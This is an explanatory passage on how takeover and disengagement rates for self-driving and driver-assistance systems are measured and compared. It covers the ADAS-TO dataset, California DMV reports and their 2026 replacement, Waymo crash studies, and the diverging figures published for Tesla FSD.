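Large datasets have the same problem. In the March 2026 version of ADAS-TO, Wang and colleagues report that ten of the 327 drivers supplied 40.4% of the clips. Those ten averaged more than 600 clips each, while the other drivers averaged about 29. Across all drivers, the mean was 48 clips and the median was 15.

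A standard formula estimates how many independent takeovers would carry the same information:

effective number = number of takeovers ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between takeovers by the same driver, from 0 for none to 1 if they are all alike. The cluster size, m, is the number of takeovers per driver, averaged over takeovers so that drivers with more takeovers count for more. In ADAS-TO, m is at least 273. If ρ were 0.1, a modest value chosen for illustration, the 15,659 takeovers would carry no more information than about 555 independent ones. An analyst who used the ordinary mean of 48 for m would get about 2,750 and be too confident in the results.

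Takeover rates are hardest to compare between cars, because they also depend on who is driving. If a make has 500 clips from 40 owners, averaging over those owners may reveal something about the car, but if all 500 come from one enthusiast, nobody can separate the car's effect from the driver's. Torque thresholds also differ between makes, so two cars can record different numbers of takeovers even with the same driver.

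Researchers can reduce the influence of heavy contributors by calculating a figure for each driver and then averaging those figures, as the Porsche team did. Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone training a model on ADAS-TO keep all of a driver's clips in either the training data or the test data. Neither step would produce a takeover rate from ADAS-TO, because its short clips leave out most of the driving without takeovers.

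### California's disengagement reports

California has published takeover figures for individual companies for about a decade. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses tests of self-driving cars and has required the companies running them to report disengagements every year. Claims Journal (2020) called these reports the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States.

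The legal definition of "disengagement" did not include every deactivation of the automated system, so switching it off for a lunch break would not count. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, covers deactivations with a test driver in the car if the system detects a failure in its own technology or if safe operation requires the driver to take "immediate manual control". For cars without a driver, it covers deactivations needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

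Test drivers also differ from ordinary motorists. Under the California Code of Regulations, they are employees, contractors or designees of the manufacturer, and they must know the limitations of its technology.

The latest reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog (2026), a Californian campaign group, extracted the mileage and disengagements of three companies from the DMV's data. The intervals in the table assume a Poisson distribution.

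| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

The interval for Zoox is wide because Zoox had only 20 disengagements. Its ends are the miles driven divided by 12.2 and by 30.9, the lowest and highest averages compatible with a count of 20. Nuro drove about an eighth as far, but its rate is more precise because it had 244 disengagements.

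None of the three intervals overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. Chance is also unlikely to explain Nuro's decline from the year before, when it averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement, with an interval of about 1,690 to 2,500.

Nuro's earlier figures make it harder to attribute the decline to a change in the technology. According to The Verge's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, the company reported 34 disengagements in 68,762 miles in 2019, or one per 2,022 miles, which is almost exactly its 2024 rate. The software probably improved over those five years, so harder tests or a change in what the company reported may have hidden the improvement.

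### What the intervals leave out

Poisson intervals allow for chance but not for differences in the roads. In an invented example, two companies each test for 100,000 miles. Company A disengages half as often as Company B in the city and half as often on the motorway, but does most of its driving in the city:

| | Company A: miles | Company A: disengagements | Company B: miles | Company B: disengagements |
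|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 90,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Motorway | 10,000 | 1 | 90,000 | 18 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **91** | **100,000** | **38** |
| **Miles per disengagement** | | **1,099** | | **2,632** |

Company B looks more than twice as good overall, although its system does worse on both kinds of road. An analyst can correct for the difference in road mix by applying each company's rates to the same mix. With half the miles in the city and half on the motorway, Company A would average 1,818 miles per disengagement and Company B 909.

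Analysts cannot use California's reports to correct takeover rates for road type. Companies had to state the type of road for every disengagement, but they reported their miles only as a monthly total for each car. The reports therefore show how many disengagements happened on motorways, but not how many miles the cars drove there.

Companies could also interpret the rule differently. The Robot Report says that each one decides for itself what a disengagement is. The wording leaves room for this, since somebody has to judge whether safe operation "required" the driver to act. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for an earlier revision of the rules records that a commenter asked the department for directions that would make the reports more specific and consistent.

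Even the DMV has described the definition in different ways. WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* quotes the department's original explanation that companies should not report "each common or routine disengagement". In 2026, the department wrote that the rule had covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. If two companies interpreted the rule in these two ways, the one that reported routine disengagements would look worse.

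Publishing takeover rates gives companies a reason to improve their rates without improving their cars. A company can test on easier roads or tell its drivers to wait a little longer before stepping in. Waiting longer is dangerous, and a cautious company that trains its drivers to act early would look worse than one that takes more risks.

A single rate can also hide opposite trends. DEKRA, a vehicle-inspection company, describes an analysis of the Californian reports for 2014 to 2019 in which disengagements started by the system fell as companies gained experience, but those started by test drivers rose slightly. The researchers thought the drivers might have lost confidence in the technology or come to know its limits better.

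California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) states that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also exclude driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to offer the technology to the public. Waymo's 19,234 miles per disengagement therefore describes its test driving, not its commercial service.

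### Why California dropped the metric

Regulators had been planning to collect more of this data. A 2024 draft would have replaced the annual disengagement reports with monthly ones and added reports from companies with deployment permits. San Francisco's transport agency welcomed both changes in a letter to the DMV, written before the formal proposal (SFMTA, 2024).

The companies objected. They argued that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons, especially during tests, and that other measures have a closer connection to safety. In California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, the department accepts this argument and removes disengagement reporting altogether. Companies must instead report:

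- system failures, when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving
- immobilisations of driverless cars
- hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, if the car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s
- the miles driven in tests each month

Companies have 120 days after the rules take effect to set up these reports. For each system failure, they must give the time, the coordinates and a plain-language description of the cause.

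The change excludes takeovers for lunch breaks and those prompted only by nerves, but it may also exclude some that matter. Suppose a test car fails to detect a motorcycle and the driver steers away. If the sensors and software are working as designed, the company could argue that there was no malfunction to report. Another company might report the same event, because the DMV's list of causes includes software issues and the actions of other road users. Reporting still depends on the company's judgement, but the company now has to judge why the system went wrong instead of whether the driver had to act.

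Hard-braking reports would include some of these cases, but only if the car braked hard while still driving itself. If a driver takes over early and steers smoothly around the motorcycle, the takeover might not appear in either report.

Some public bodies wanted companies to keep reporting disengagements. SFCTA's *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) listed the disengagement rate as one of five measures the DMV should require, alongside the rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilisations. Because the authority accepted that context affects all of these rates, it asked for miles broken down by place, type of road and time of day, which would allow the kind of correction needed in the example of the invented companies.

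It also found a basic error in the denominators of the 2025 proposal. A company applying for a permit would have reported collisions for the past 12 months but miles for the whole life of its previous permit. Dividing collisions by those miles would make a company look safer the longer it had held the permit. According to SFCTA, the disengagement figures had the same mismatch.

SFCTA also objected that the proposal let companies move to the next stage after only 50,000 test miles. That distance is too short to measure low disengagement rates reliably. If disengagements follow a Poisson distribution, a company that averages one per 60,000 miles has about a 43% chance of recording none in 50,000 miles, and a company with twice that rate still has about a 19% chance. SFCTA wanted at least 1 million miles, over which the first company would average about 17 disengagements and the second about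 33.

Consumer Watchdog uses the figures to argue against letting Uber operate robotaxis with Nuro's technology. It was also campaigning against an Uber ballot measure at the time, so it was not a neutral analyst. Still, a low number of miles per disengagement is a fair reason to ask a company what is going wrong, especially if outsiders have no better data. The group had earlier defended the reports on those grounds, with a spokesman saying that crash and disengagement reports give the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology".

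### Crash rates for driverless cars

Once a company runs cars without drivers, crash rates measure safety more directly than disengagement counts, which depend on what test drivers feared would happen. Crash rates can also be compared with those of human drivers, who have no automation to disengage.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per million miles. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

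These comparisons also depend on which crashes are counted. Companies must report even minor crashes involving automation to the federal government, while human drivers often do not report a scrape to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the Level 4 vehicle crashes. Including the rest would have made Waymo look much worse than it was, but judging each crash takes so much work that the researchers do not think the method can continue as the fleets grow.

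Zoox had about three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo in 2025, yet the IIHS results show that Waymo had far fewer crashes than human drivers. The results do not show whether Zoox's cars are safer than Waymo's, because they apply only to the driverless vehicles in the study and the comparison with human drivers covers only Waymo.

Crash rates are also limited because serious crashes are rare and provide evidence only after people have been hurt. During early tests, disengagements may be the only events frequent enough to analyse. At Level 2, a low crash rate depends on the driver as well as the automation, so it cannot show how well the automation would perform by itself.

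### Three figures for Tesla's supervised system

California's disengagement reports exclude systems below Level 3, so they do not cover Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Most published figures for FSD come from volunteers or Tesla, and they differ greatly.

The best-known volunteer record is the FSD Community Tracker. Tesla owners log problems on the car's screen during a trip, and Fortune (2025) reports that the top contributors receive weekly recognition. A disengagement counts as critical if it involved safety, such as when the driver took over to avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light. Taking over because the car is in the wrong lane is non-critical, and a light tap on the accelerator counts only as an "intervention".

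In July 2025, the tracker showed a critical disengagement about every 340 miles for the latest version of FSD. By June 2026, the figure for version 14 was about 1,950 miles, according to Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, an analysis on a personal blog. Some of this increase probably reflects better software, but the tracker's figures are unstable when there is little data. Version 14.1 briefly reached 9,300 miles in city driving, based on a few early users with unusually smooth drives, and the figure fell sharply as more people joined. In early 2025, Electrek reported a smaller drop in the highway figure for version 13, from 723 to 624 miles, after the number of logged miles nearly doubled.

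Roth tried to separate the software's effect from differences between drivers by comparing the same drivers on versions 13 and 14. Only 17 of the 387 contributors had usable values for both versions, and for 12 of them the share of drives without a critical disengagement rose or stayed level. The calculation leaves out anyone who had no critical disengagements on one of the versions, which was the case for 76% of the version 14 records, so it excludes many of the drivers for whom the new version worked best. The 387 contributors are not a random sample either, since they tend to be keen and experienced users.

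According to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, Tesla said on 10 August 2026 that FSD could drive more than 25,000 miles between driver interventions. Basenor sells Tesla accessories, and its article does not explain what Tesla counts as an intervention. The Next Web gives a much lower figure, an average of around 25 miles between interventions.

The highest of these figures is a thousand times the lowest, and the tracker's 1,950 miles falls between them. No plausible difference in roads or drivers would explain such a gap, so the definitions must differ. Counting every tap on the accelerator could easily give 25 miles, while counting only the takeovers that Tesla later judged necessary might give 25,000. Nobody outside Tesla can check this unless the company publishes its definition and data.

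Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dashboard prepared for European regulators, sorts collision rates by road type but does not adjust for traffic, weather or time of day. It warns that these conditions may affect when drivers choose to use FSD. That would also affect intervention rates. If drivers switch FSD off before heavy rain, for example, the remaining FSD miles are easier than average.

Drivers may also avoid intervening because they want to keep up a streak of miles without an intervention. TeslaOracle, a website about Tesla's cars, describes an update that shows the distance driven since the last intervention and the driver's longest streak. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) publicises a coast-to-coast drive of more than 2,700 miles without an intervention. In the takeover formula, wanting to protect a streak raises c, the cost of acting. A driver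 900 miles into a personal record may let the car take a bend too fast, which lowers the intervention rate even though the software hasn't changed.

Roth compares the tracker's figure with about 30,000 city miles per disengagement, which he gives as Waymo's rate when it removed its safety drivers. He estimates that Tesla will reach an equivalent rate around 2031. However, the tracker's data come from unpaid owners who decide for themselves what to log, while Waymo's come from trained employees reporting under a legal definition. If Roth had started from Tesla's own figure of 25,000 miles, the same method would have given a date several years earlier.
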